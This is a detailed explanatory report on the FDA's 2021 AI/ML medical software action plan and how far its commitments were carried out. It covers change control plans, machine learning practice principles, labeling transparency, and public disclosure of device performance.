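# The FDA's January 2021 action plan for AI medical software, and how far it was carried out

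## What the FDA promised in 2021 and how to tell whether it was done

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Its seven-page *AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device Action Plan*, released on January 12, 2021, covers medical devices that consist of software built with machine learning (ML), a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers train a program on data instead of writing out its rules. The plan's five parts deal with a regulatory framework for software that changes after sale, good machine learning practice, transparency to users, methods for addressing bias, and monitoring of products in ordinary clinical use. The FDA wrote the plan in response to comments on its April 2019 discussion paper.

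### Software, routes to market and changes

Software as a medical device (SaMD) is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware medical device. A phone app that analyzes a photograph of a mole can be SaMD, but the program that drives an infusion pump is not, because the pump cannot work without it. Software for hospital administration or for keeping patient records is not a medical device.

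Before selling a device, a manufacturer usually has to send the FDA a marketing submission, though some low-risk devices are exempt. There are three routes, and which one applies depends mainly on risk. In a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The De Novo route is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no such equivalent. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the riskiest devices, and the manufacturer has to prove safety and effectiveness without relying on equivalence to an existing product.

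FDA authorization covers a device as the agency reviewed it. Federal regulations require the maker of a device on the 510(k) route to submit again before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use (what the device may do, for which patients and conditions). The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) presents this rule as a flowchart. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the software to its cleared specification, probably needs no new submission. A change probably needs one if it creates a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

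Three details of this guidance are important for machine learning. First, a significant effect counts whether it is good or bad, so a manufacturer that retrains an algorithm to make it markedly more accurate must probably file a new submission. Second, successful test results do not remove this duty. Third, the manufacturer must compare each new version with the device in its last clearance, not with the version before it, so a run of small changes can add up to a large one. Similarly, changes to PMA devices that affect safety or effectiveness need a supplemental application.

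A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process after release, so the same scan might produce one answer in March and another in June. The AI products that the FDA had authorized by 2019 were typically locked. The FDA conceded in its April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications*, that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies". According to a law-firm commentary on JD Supra (2019), a manufacturer might therefore have to go back to the FDA whenever its algorithm learned something, which would be unworkable for both.

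That is the extreme case, since the rule covers only significant changes. But the rule also depends on somebody deciding on a change, assessing it and then releasing it, and when an algorithm updates itself, there is no obvious time to do the assessment. The rule also affects locked products, because their makers retrain them by hand between versions. Lenz (2021), in *FDA Continues Discussion of AI/ML Software Medical Devices*, noted that such retraining often improves performance or widens the population a product can serve, which are the kinds of changes that require a new submission.

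### The 2019 discussion paper

The FDA's proposal was based on four principles. Manufacturers would run an effective quality system and follow good machine learning practice (GMLP), meaning agreed practices for data, training, testing and documentation. The FDA would review the device before sale, and could also review a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) at the same time, which lets the manufacturer make listed changes later without a new marketing submission. Manufacturers would monitor the device and manage the risks of each change. Finally, they would report to users and the FDA on the device's real-world performance, meaning how well it works in ordinary clinical use.

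The FDA sorted the changes themselves into three types:

- **Performance.** The manufacturer retrains the software on more data of the same kind, and it becomes better at spotting suspicious lesions in mammograms, for example. The claims about its use stay as they were.
- **Inputs.** The software accepts new sources or kinds of data, such as images from another company's CT scanner, again with no change in intended use.
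- **Intended use.** The manufacturer claims something new, perhaps that a product for adults now works for children, or that an aid to diagnosis now delivers the diagnosis.

How much a change of the last type matters depends on the medical risk, which the FDA judges with a grid borrowed from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators to which it belongs. The IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) rates a product on two scales. The first is the significance of its output to a medical decision. The software may treat or diagnose, drive clinical management (for instance, by aiding a diagnosis or identifying urgent cases), or only inform that management. The second is whether the patient's condition is critical, serious or non-serious. Software that treats or diagnoses a critical condition, where accurate or timely action is vital to avoid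 death or lasting disability, is in category IV, the highest. Each step down either scale lowers the category by one, to a minimum of I.

The IMDRF puts software that analyzes heart-rate data to help a clinician diagnose an arrhythmia in category II, because it drives management in a serious condition. If the manufacturer began marketing the same program as making the diagnosis itself, it would move up to category III. The grid is a shared vocabulary, not a legal classification. The IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the grid without replacing it, and acknowledges that regulators have come to interpret the term SaMD in different ways.

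The FDA said that the discussion paper was not guidance, even in draft. The agency was also unsure whether it could carry out the whole approach without Congress. It said the approach "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully", and repeated the warning in a footnote about new ways for manufacturers to report performance.

It put 18 questions to the public. Three were about the types of change, three about GMLP, five about the contents of a change plan, three about how the FDA should review changes that fall outside such a plan, and four about transparency and monitoring. None was about bias. According to JD Supra, one commenter objected that the FDA had not discussed bias as a significant risk, although clinical trials and insurance records leave some patients out. Bias later became one of the action plan's five parts.

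The comment period closed on June 3, 2019. The FDA later wrote of "hundreds of comments", but Smith, Abhari and colleagues (2020), in *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework*, found 130 on the public docket in August 2019, or 125 without duplicates and spam. Comments that arrived later may account for the difference. Industry sent 64 of the 125, and individual consumers sent four. At least 63% came from parties with financial ties to industry, and 86% cited no scientific literature. Smith and colleagues did not classify the comments by opinion, so their figures cannot show that industry swayed the plan in its favor. The plan has a paragraph called "What we heard" under each of its five headings, and what the FDA heard in 2019 came largely from the companies it regulates, though it also held a meeting on patients' trust in AI devices in October 2020.

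### The five commitments

**The framework for changes.** Commenters liked the idea of a PCCP. They wanted the FDA to cover more types of change and asked what a "focused review" of a revised plan would contain and how long it would take. The FDA replied that it would "update the proposed framework" and that this would include issuing draft guidance on the PCCP. It said, "Our goal is to publish this draft guidance in 2021." It also planned to refine the list of suitable changes and settle the details of the focused review, but gave no date for either.

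**Good machine learning practice.** Several bodies were already writing standards, and commenters asked the FDA to help make them consistent. The agency promised to "encourage harmonization", which meant "deepening its work" in groups it mostly belonged to already, including committees of the international standards organizations and an IMDRF working group on AI devices. The FDA did not say that it would write the practices itself.

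**Transparency to users.** Commenters said manufacturers needed to describe the data that trained the algorithm, the relevance of its inputs, its logic where possible, the role of its output and the evidence of its performance. The FDA's next step was to "hold a public workshop" on how labeling (the information that accompanies a device) supports transparency. It intended to consider what it learned there when identifying the information it would recommend for labels. The workshop was a firm commitment, but the recommendation, which is what users would notice, was only an intention that depended on the workshop.

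**Bias and robustness.** Commenters said better methods were needed to evaluate and address bias, and to make algorithms robust when clinical conditions change. The FDA pointed out that algorithms trained on historical data tend to reproduce the biases in those data, and that health care already varies by race, ethnicity and income. It promised to "support regulatory science efforts" to develop such methods, and named research collaborations with the University of California San Francisco, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, all already running. This part of the plan would not require manufacturers to test for bias.

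**Real-world performance.** This part drew practical questions about what reference data manufacturers should measure their products against, how responsibility for oversight should be divided, and how much data should go to the FDA and how often. The agency answered none of them. It said it would "work with stakeholders who are piloting" real-world monitoring on a voluntary basis, hoping the pilots would help it develop a framework for collecting and validating performance measures. This was something of a retreat from 2019, when the FDA wrote that it would expect manufacturers with an approved change plan to commit to monitoring and to send it periodic reports.

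| Promise, in the FDA's verbs | Concrete output named | Date named |
|---|---|---|
| "Update the proposed framework" for changes to SaMD | Draft guidance on the PCCP | 2021, as a "goal" |
| "Encourage harmonization" of GMLP | None | None |
| "Hold a public workshop" on labeling and transparency | One workshop | None |
| "Support regulatory science efforts" on bias and robustness | None | None |
| "Work with stakeholders who are piloting" performance monitoring | None of the FDA's own | None |

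The plan therefore gave one date and two outputs that an outsider could look for. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2021), a commentary from Harvard Law School, complained within weeks that there was a single timeframe, and "only '2021' at that". *FDA Releases AI ML Action Plan* (2021), from the American College of Radiology (ACR), said the agency intended to take all five actions "over the next year", although the FDA had set no such deadline.

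The plan was also what the ACR called a "non-binding policy document", so a missed date would carry no legal penalty. Bakul Patel, then director of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said in the FDA press release that the plan would "continue to evolve over time".

Even the guidance the FDA promised would have limited force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), guidance states the agency's current thinking and legally binds neither the public nor the FDA. A manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the underlying statutes and regulations. FDA staff, however, may depart from guidance only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement, which gives the documents much of their practical force. For guidance on anything new or complex, the FDA normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and review them before it issues a final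 version. The regulation sets no deadline for finalizing a draft, so the FDA could fully meet its 2021 goal and still leave manufacturers with only a draft for years.

### Two tests

Readers can check the draft guidance and the workshop by looking up whether and when each appeared. The other three commitments were to "encourage" or "support" work, and the FDA could meet that wording by sending a delegate to a committee or funding a single project. A fairer test for those three is whether the work achieved the purpose the FDA gave for it. The GMLP work should have produced consensus documents that developers and regulators can use, the bias work should have produced working methods for finding and removing bias, and the monitoring pilots should have led to the framework they were supposed to inform.

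The other test is whether each output improved what it was meant to improve. Do manufacturers update their devices sooner, and safely? Can clinicians find out what data trained a product? Does the product work as well for women as for men, and as well for Black patients as for white ones (subgroup performance)? Does anyone notice when its accuracy falls because patients, equipment or clinical practice have changed (performance drift)? These are the questions that matter to patients, but the FDA set no measure or starting value for any of them.

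Even a clear improvement would be hard to credit to the plan, because much of the work had already begun. In February 2020, eleven months before the plan, the FDA authorized the first cardiac ultrasound software that uses AI to guide its user, and that device already had a PCCP. The university research and the IMDRF working group also predate the plan. Standards bodies and foreign regulators were pushing in similar directions, and Congress, whose help the FDA had said it might need, might do the same. There is also no comparison group, because every manufacturer selling in the United States dealt with the same agency during those years. It is easier to tell whether the plan failed. If clinicians still cannot find out what data a device was trained on, the transparency commitment has not achieved its purpose, however many workshops the FDA has held.

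## Letting a device change without a new review

The FDA's action plan gave a date for only one of its promises, to publish draft guidance on change plans in 2021. The FDA published the draft on April 3, 2023, fifteen months late. The final version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), followed on December 4, 2024, almost four years after the action plan.

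On December 29, 2022, before the draft came out, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law under which the FDA regulates devices. A manufacturer now needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change consistent with a PCCP the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may require that a plan include performance requirements, labeling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended. The section largely settled the agency's 2019 doubt about its legal authority. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, an FDA official explained that the section covers every type of device, not only software.

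The agency had been trying such plans case by case for years. The FDA says that by 2019 it had explored them with several genetic sequencing tests. The cardiac ultrasound software of February 2020 had a PCCP nearly three years before Congress acted. The statute and the guidance gave other manufacturers published terms for plans that a few had already negotiated.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 under the same title, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency's summary describes the same three-part plan and routes to market as the 2024 version, and lists no changes.

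### What a plan contains

In 2019 the FDA divided a change plan into two parts. The "pre-specifications" set out what the manufacturer wanted the algorithm to become, and the "algorithm change protocol" set out how it would get there safely. In the December 2024 text, the FDA renamed both and added a third part:

- **Description of modifications** (the old pre-specifications). The manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often updates will come, whether people or the software itself will make them, and whether every site will get the same version.
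- **Modification protocol** (the old algorithm change protocol). For each listed change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment** (new). The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

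In 2019 the FDA described the pre-specifications as a "region of potential changes" around the original device. By 2024 it wanted "only a limited number of modifications that are specific". This gives developers less freedom to explore, because they have to know in advance which changes they want to make. That is easy enough when they are retraining on more data of the same kind, but a list of planned changes doesn't cover a useful change they discover only through retraining.

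### From a finished change to its release

The FDA's flowchart starts with a change the manufacturer wants to make and checks it against the plan. Two earlier questions decide whether a plan could cover the change at all. In order, the procedure is:

1. **Would the change need a new submission if there were no plan?** If not, the manufacturer records it in its quality system and releases it. PCCPs are only for changes that would otherwise go to the FDA.
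2. **Does the device stay within its intended use?** If not, no PCCP can cover the change, and the manufacturer has to file a new marketing submission.
3. **Does the authorized plan list the change?** If not, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change needs a new submission. In one FDA example, a company retrains its shoulder ultrasound software and finds that it now works better in some of the children it already serves. The company cannot put that on the label without a new submission, because the plan did not mention it.
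4. **Did the manufacturer follow the protocol, and did the new version pass?** If the version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. It may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. If the manufacturer departed from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission even if the results are good. The FDA's example is ventilator software whose maker had to change its reference standard, the "correct answers" against which it scores the software.

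If the answer to all four questions is yes, the manufacturer releases the update, documents it and revises the labeling. If it releases a significant change outside the terms of its predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek seizure or an injunction. PCCPs are optional, and a manufacturer that has one may still file an ordinary submission for a change.

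### What narrowed after 2019

One of the FDA's 2019 examples was software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer planned for the software to also alert nurses directly in high-confidence cases once it was accurate enough. The FDA classed this as a change related to intended use, but would still have allowed it without further review.

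The 2024 guidance includes the same software but drops the nurse alerts. The planned changes are now higher sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes the software catches) and compatibility with more X-ray machines. None of the plans in the new examples covers a change comparable to the nurse alerts, though the FDA did not expressly rule them out.

The intensive-care example changed less. The software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and in both documents the manufacturer may reduce false alarms without a new review as long as sensitivity is maintained. In both, retraining also unexpectedly lets the software detect instability before it starts (15 minutes before, in the 2019 version). The manufacturer designed the agreed tests for detection, so it may not market this as prediction without going back to the FDA. In 2019 the agency said it "may review" a new plan in such a case,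 but in 2024 it said the manufacturer would need a new marketing submission.

A footnote limited the 2019 category of "intended use" changes to those within the parameters of the use the FDA had already authorized. The agency was still willing to consider plans for adding a new patient population if the manufacturer had at first lacked the evidence to include it. The 2024 text is stricter. A device must stay within its intended use, a limit for which the FDA cites section 515C, and generally within its indications for use, which state the conditions and patients it is for. A plan can cover better performance in a subgroup of those patients, but normally not the addition of a new group.

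The FDA did not keep "focused review" as a separate procedure. A manufacturer that wants to revise its plan generally has to file a new submission. This can sometimes be a special 510(k), which is for changes to a company's own device that well-established methods can evaluate. The FDA says it will concentrate on what has changed, but it does not promise to look only at the plan or say how long the review will take.

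The FDA "will consider" plans that include automatic updates. It suggests that manufacturers limit how far the software may change itself, and recommends that they talk to its reviewers first. In all six of its worked examples, however, the manufacturer makes and tests the changes, so makers of adaptive algorithms, which were the reason for the 2019 paper, still have no example to follow.

Commenters on the 2023 draft asked for more types of change, and the FDA says it clarified the list in response. The best argument for allowing more types is that developers cannot predict everything retraining will produce, so a list excludes useful surprises such as the early warning in intensive care. Manufacturers also want to make changes faster. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from a company that has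 used a PCCP, argues that improvements could take years to reach patients under the older rules. Review accounts for only part of that time. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the median 510(k) review for such a device took 151 days in 2024. Much of the remaining time goes into gathering evidence, which a manufacturer with a PCCP still has to do.

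The FDA set the limits mainly because it has to judge a version that does not exist yet. It can judge a change that is specific and has a pass mark, but it says most changes to the indications for use would be difficult to assess in advance. This reasoning is convincing for new patient groups, for whom there may be no good test data when the manufacturer writes the plan, but less convincing for the nurse alerts, which depended on a performance threshold the manufacturer would have fixed beforehand.

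### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is software that analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors recognize idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, before resorting to a biopsy. The FDA authorized it with a PCCP in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe an update that the manufacturer, IMVARIA, made under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air the patient can forcibly breathe out). If these are missing, the software uses version 1. The FDA lists added inputs "such as age" among the changes that may suit a PCCP.

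The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (patients with the disease whom it flagged) | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity (patients without the disease whom it did not flag) | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |

The versions disagreed about only ten patients. The counts imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine, so these data cannot rule out that the update made no difference. The paper calls the improvement modest and not statistically significant. On thin-slice scans, the kind the company intends the product for, version 2 found 23 of 40 cases and version 1 found 22.

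But the plan required only that version 2 be "non-inferior", which here meant less than 10 percentage points worse. The researchers estimated a range of plausible values for the difference between the versions, and the update would pass if the bottom of that range was above −10. The range was −1.2 to +9.1 points for sensitivity and −0.5 to +3.7 for specificity, so the update passed easily.

A ten-point margin is large for this device. It corresponds to about eight of the 83 patients, and version 1 found only 34 of them. The company based the margin on the statistical uncertainty about version 1, whose true sensitivity could have been as low as 31%, rather than on how many extra missed diagnoses doctors would accept.

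As a second safeguard, the plan required the update, like version 1, to show a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%. With 83 patients and the usual 5% significance level, passing the sensitivity test requires about 33 detections, so version 2 could have found at most one case fewer than version 1 and still passed. In a much larger test group, though, a version that truly caught 32% of cases instead of 41% could pass both sensitivity tests.

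IMVARIA had already used these 300 patients to validate version 1. Reusing them means that any difference in results must come from the software, but it gives weaker evidence of how version 2 will perform on new patients. Developers who know how the old version performed on a test set may unintentionally choose changes that suit that set, and this risk grows with each reuse. The company trained version 2 on other patients, and the authors acknowledge that their validation was not independent. The cases date from 2005 to 2018, so they cannot show how the software performs with newer scanners. The FDA does not forbid reusing test data, but it wants manufacturers to explain how they will avoid tailoring the software to the test and how they will add newer data.

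### How small losses add up

Version 2 of Fibresolve had only one predecessor, but in a longer series of updates, each version could be slightly worse than the one before and still pass. Drug-trial researchers call this decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), for the kind of plan the FDA had proposed that year.

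Their simulated device began with a sensitivity and specificity of about 79%, and the margin was 5 points. Its manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Every proposal was within the margin, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. When the approval rule compared each proposal only with the last approved version, the device went through about nine updates and ended at 71.5% sensitivity and 71.9% specificity.

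Comparing each proposal with the original device stopped this decline, but it failed in another simulation. In that simulation, the device first became much better than the original, and later proposals alternated between getting worse and getting better. Many of the worse versions passed because they were compared only with the original, and sensitivity ended at 74.9%. Sensitivity ended at 79.9% under a rule that compared each proposal with every version approved so far and used stricter statistics to allow for repeated testing. That rule prevented bio-creep in both simulations.

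The FDA's recommendation falls between these rules, asking manufacturers to test a new version against both the original device and the last modified one. This limits how far a device can fall below its original performance, but it does not protect later gains. A device that had improved from 70% to 80% could slip back a few points at a time, with each version close to the last and none worse than the original. Comparing each new version with all earlier ones would prevent that. The FDA's appendix of sample questions mentions comparison with "previously validated versions, including the original version", so its reviewers could ask for this.

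When every proposed version in a simulation was a large improvement, the stricter rule delayed some of them, and average performance was about two points lower than when each version was compared only with the last one. The rule also did worse than making no changes when conditions shifted so much that the better version at one time was the worse one later. In that simulation the device averaged about 69%, against 71% for one that never changed. Feng and colleagues therefore suggested that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. The FDA has not adopted such a regular review. A manufacturer's next submission should summarize the changes it has made under its plan, but the agency does not intend to review their adequacy again.

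### How many devices have a plan

Almarie and colleagues found PCCPs in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 machine learning devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. Of the 125 radiology devices, 15 had plans. American manufacturers had plans for 17 of their 71 devices, and foreign manufacturers for 11 of their 97. The researchers think the total is low because manufacturers are unsure how to use the plans.

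The timing may explain the figure just as much. The final guidance came out on December 4, so almost all of these manufacturers had filed their submissions when there was only a draft. The figure is better read as a baseline than as a measure of the guidance's effect. It also counts plans, and a manufacturer may hold a PCCP for years without releasing an update under it. The FDA does not treat that as a breach.

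## Good machine learning practice and information for users

The FDA moved faster on good machine learning practice (GMLP) than on change plans, even though it had set no deadline for it. On October 27, 2021, nine months after the action plan, the agency published ten guiding principles with Health Canada and the United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

### The ten principles

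The full text is in the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). Grouped by the developer's tasks, and with their original numbers, the principles are:

| Task | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Design | Involve people from several disciplines throughout the product's life (1). Follow good software engineering and security practices (2). Fit the model to the available data and the intended use (6). |
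| Data | Use study participants and data that represent the intended patients (3). Keep training data independent of test data (4). Base the reference standard, or "correct answers", on the best available methods (5). |
| Testing | Judge how well the human and the AI perform together, not only the model alone (7). Test under clinically relevant conditions (8). |
| Users | Give them clear, essential information (9). |
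| Monitoring | Watch how the model performs in use, and manage the risks of retraining it (10). |

The principles set aims without thresholds. Principle 3, for example, calls for a sample "of adequate size" and leaves the developer to decide what is adequate. Principle 9 is more specific, in that users should learn how the model performs in appropriate subgroups, what data the developer used to train and test it, which inputs it accepts and what its known limitations are.

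### Checking one principle

Principle 4, that training data and test data should be independent, is among the easiest to check. If both contain scans from the same patient, the software can score well by recognizing the patient instead of the disease. The three regulators also warn about training and test data that come from the same hospitals or were collected in the same way.

The FDA's later draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes the evidence the agency would want. The manufacturer would identify every clinical site and when the data were collected. It would also explain how it divided up the development data and kept the test data away from the developers. The FDA generally wants test data from sites not used in development. An inspector with access to the records could also compare patient identifiers in the development and test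 sets, and should find no matches.

That comparison would reveal a shared patient but not a shared quirk in the data. The FDA gives the example of photographs in which every melanoma has a ruler beside it. The software may learn to detect rulers, and it will seem very accurate if the test photographs come from the same clinics. The failure becomes visible when accuracy drops at a clinic that doesn't use rulers, but different patients or cameras could also explain the drop. A researcher could check whether the rulers were the cause by cropping them out of the original test images and scoring the software again.

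Independence is also a matter of degree. IMVARIA, for example, tested both versions of Fibresolve on the same patients. The regulators ask only that the data be "appropriately independent", so a developer could argue that reusing test patients is acceptable.

### International agreement

The harmonization that the FDA had promised to encourage came on January 27, 2025, when the IMDRF published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), which covers the same ten topics as the 2021 text in the same order. Representative data should now also reflect where patients live and what conditions they have, and this applies to monitoring data as well as training and testing data. Developers should now also consider whether users will rely on the device too much or misuse it in foreseeable ways. The change to reference standards could be read as a relaxation, because they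 must be "fit-for-purpose", whereas the 2021 text called for the best available methods. However, developers should now document why they chose their reference standards.

The FDA's web page, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, now directs readers to the IMDRF version. In more than three years the content had changed little, but many more regulators had agreed to it. The IMDRF describes the principles as "a call to action" to standards organizations and regulators, so most of the detailed practices were still to be written.

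The IMDRF began to supply that detail in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, dated April 7, 2026. The draft covers eight steps, from planning a device to withdrawing it, and links them to the ten principles. The forum advises manufacturers to ask first whether a simpler, rules-based program would do the job. They can label synthetic data (artificial data made to resemble patient records) when they create it, so that it stays traceable. If they cannot get enough data on some group of patients, they should tell users and take precautions such as extra testing at local sites. The forum also warns that hospital records partly reflect what patients could afford, so a model trained on them may not work in other settings.

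None of these documents is an enforceable standard. The IMDRF states that its draft is neither regulation nor guidance and does not imply that countries' rules are converging. The FDA also recommends AAMI CR34971, a voluntary standard on risk management for machine learning.

The FDA can, however, enforce its quality system regulation, which covers some of the same topics. For instance, manufacturers must validate a device under real or simulated conditions of use and investigate defects. Since February 2, 2026, the regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices. This harmonization is legally binding, but the regulation applies to devices in general and has no rules specific to machine learning. The FDA also says it generally does not assess compliance with the regulation when it reviews a 510(k), the route used for 159 of the 168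 machine learning devices authorized in 2024. A reviewer can still ask for more evidence before authorizing a device, so a developer who ignores the principles may have to justify that during the review.

The FDA has therefore done what it literally promised on GMLP. The usefulness of the results is less certain, because the finished documents list subjects for a developer to consider but don't explain how to prove that the work was good enough. The 2026 draft is more useful on this point but has not been finalized.

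### The transparency workshop

The FDA held the promised workshop online in October 2021, a year after its patient advisory committee met about AI devices. Shick, Webber and colleagues, all of whom worked for the FDA, described the discussion more than two years later in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024).

Participants generally accepted the FDA's working definition of transparency. It covers how clearly people receive appropriate information about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when that is available. They differed on how much was missing:

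- **Patients** wanted to know who was in the training data, and whether the software would inform their doctor's decision or replace it. They also wanted their medical records to show when a doctor had used an AI device.
- **Clinicians** said that information on training, testing and real-world performance could be hard to understand or unavailable. They asked for detailed public summaries describing the patients in the validation data, and for notice when a device changed or malfunctioned.
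- **Insurers** were worried about paying for algorithms that continue to learn, and suggested monitoring how devices perform in use.
- **Manufacturers** thought that their manuals, training and existing contacts with users were sufficient, and warned that disclosure could expose proprietary information.

Clinicians also told the FDA that they would like to trust a device without an in-depth review of whether it suits their patients. This complicates the case for disclosure, because a busy doctor may never read a table of subgroup results. The doctor's trust is justified only if someone has read them, and a hospital committee deciding which product to buy might do so.

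In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British partners issued transparency principles. These cover who needs information, why they need it, what it should include, and where, when and how to provide it (Lui and Wang, 2026, *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*). Like the GMLP principles, they are not binding.

### What the FDA would have manufacturers tell users

In its draft guidance of January 7, 2025, the FDA set out the information it would recommend for labels. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a law-firm note, says the FDA had made the draft a priority for fiscal 2024 but missed that deadline.

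Under the draft, the FDA would have manufacturers tell users:

- that the device uses AI, what the AI does and how much of the work it automates
- which inputs and machines are compatible, how to prepare the data, and what happens if an input is missing
- what the output means, how to use it and, in general terms, how the developer built the model
- where the development data came from, how large the sample was, which demographic groups it included and how experts determined the correct answers
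- where the validation data came from, how the study worked and what performance the manufacturer had set as its target
- how accurate the device is, with the statistical uncertainty, both overall and by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment
- what its known limitations are, such as having few training cases of a rare form of a disease
- how to install it, adjust it and, where safe use depends on this, monitor its performance

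The FDA suggests that manufacturers put the main points in a "model card", a short summary in a set format, but does not require one. The list includes nearly everything that commenters had asked for in 2019. It does not specifically mention the demographics of the validation data, although it does include results by subgroup.

Patients may also get less than they asked for at the workshop. The FDA wants separate, readable material for people who operate a device, interpret its results or make decisions based on them. A patient whose radiologist uses AI to read a scan may not be in that group. The draft's labeling list also does not include a note in the patient's record.

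Existing regulations already require adequate directions for use. The FDA says that clear information about the model "could be" one way to meet this requirement, so a manufacturer may choose another. McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two major trade associations argued the draft was at least partly redundant with guidance the FDA had already issued.

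In fiscal 2026 the FDA put the final version of the guidance on its "B-list", for documents it will publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency moved the guidance up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The guidance was still a draft then, and there were no reports of a final version by early December. A place on the priority list does not guarantee publication on schedule, since the draft was on one when it missed its first deadline.

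### What the public can see

Labels mainly serve the people who use a device. Everyone else depends on the public summary, the document that the FDA releases about each authorized device. Almarie and colleagues went through the summaries of all 168 machine learning devices on the FDA's list for 2024 and extracted the same items from each by hand:

| Information in the public summary | Devices (of 168) | Share |
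|---|---|---|
| Sex of the patients | 73 | 43.5% |
| Race or ethnicity of the patients | 26 | 15.5% |
| Sensitivity | 54 | 32.1% |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 49 | 29.2% |

The accuracy figures make the reporting look worse than it is. Sensitivity and specificity suit software that gives a yes-or-no answer, but software that outlines a tumor or sharpens an image needs other measures, so a summary without sensitivity and specificity may still contain evidence of accuracy. The demographic figures may overstate how well the summaries cover different groups, because a summary can state that 12% of the patients were Black without giving any results for those patients. Only 46 of the 168 devices were software as a medical device, the category in the action plan's title, so the figures mostly describe AI in other devices.

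Disclosure seems to have improved. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* cites a count by the news outlet STAT of 161 AI products that the FDA authorized between 2012 and 2020. Public documents gave the amount of validation data for 73 of these products, including 13 with a breakdown by gender and seven with one by race. That is 18% and 10% of the 73, or 8% and 4% of all 161 if the other products disclosed neither. Either way, the 2024 shares are higher, especially for sex. Almarie and colleagues make a similar comparison for race and ethnicity, citing a review that found this information for 3.6% of 692 devices authorized from 1995 to 2023.

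These counts used different methods, and none of them can show why disclosure improved. The FDA's list for labels cannot be the reason, because it came out in January 2025, after the agency had authorized all 168 devices. The 2021 principles may have helped, but so may the FDA's separate guidance on reporting results by sex, age and race.

### The summary and the file behind it

Manufacturers can fairly respond to such figures that the FDA reviews a much larger file than it publishes, and that law and confidentiality limit what it can release. A summary that does not mention subgroup testing therefore does not prove that the manufacturer skipped it or that the FDA failed to ask about it. Lui and Wang make this point too, though they criticize the summaries. The 15.5% is best read as a measure of what outsiders can find out about race and ethnicity, not of how many manufacturers collected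 the data.

But clinicians can't use test results that are kept confidential. Suppose a program detects 90% of strokes overall but only 75% in patients over 80. The FDA might know this and reasonably conclude that the program does more good than harm. A hospital with many elderly patients would still want to know, so that its doctors could recheck scans the program had marked as normal. It would also need the original accuracy figures to tell whether the program was getting worse. A patient over 80 might want to ask whether the doctor had relied on the program alone.

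Published research often does not supply the missing information. Abulibdeh and colleagues at the University of Toronto examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. They could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices*. Three of the devices had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. The share of devices with published evidence is higher, though still under half, when less demanding studies are counted. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found peer-reviewed results for 39.4% of the 691 devices it covered.

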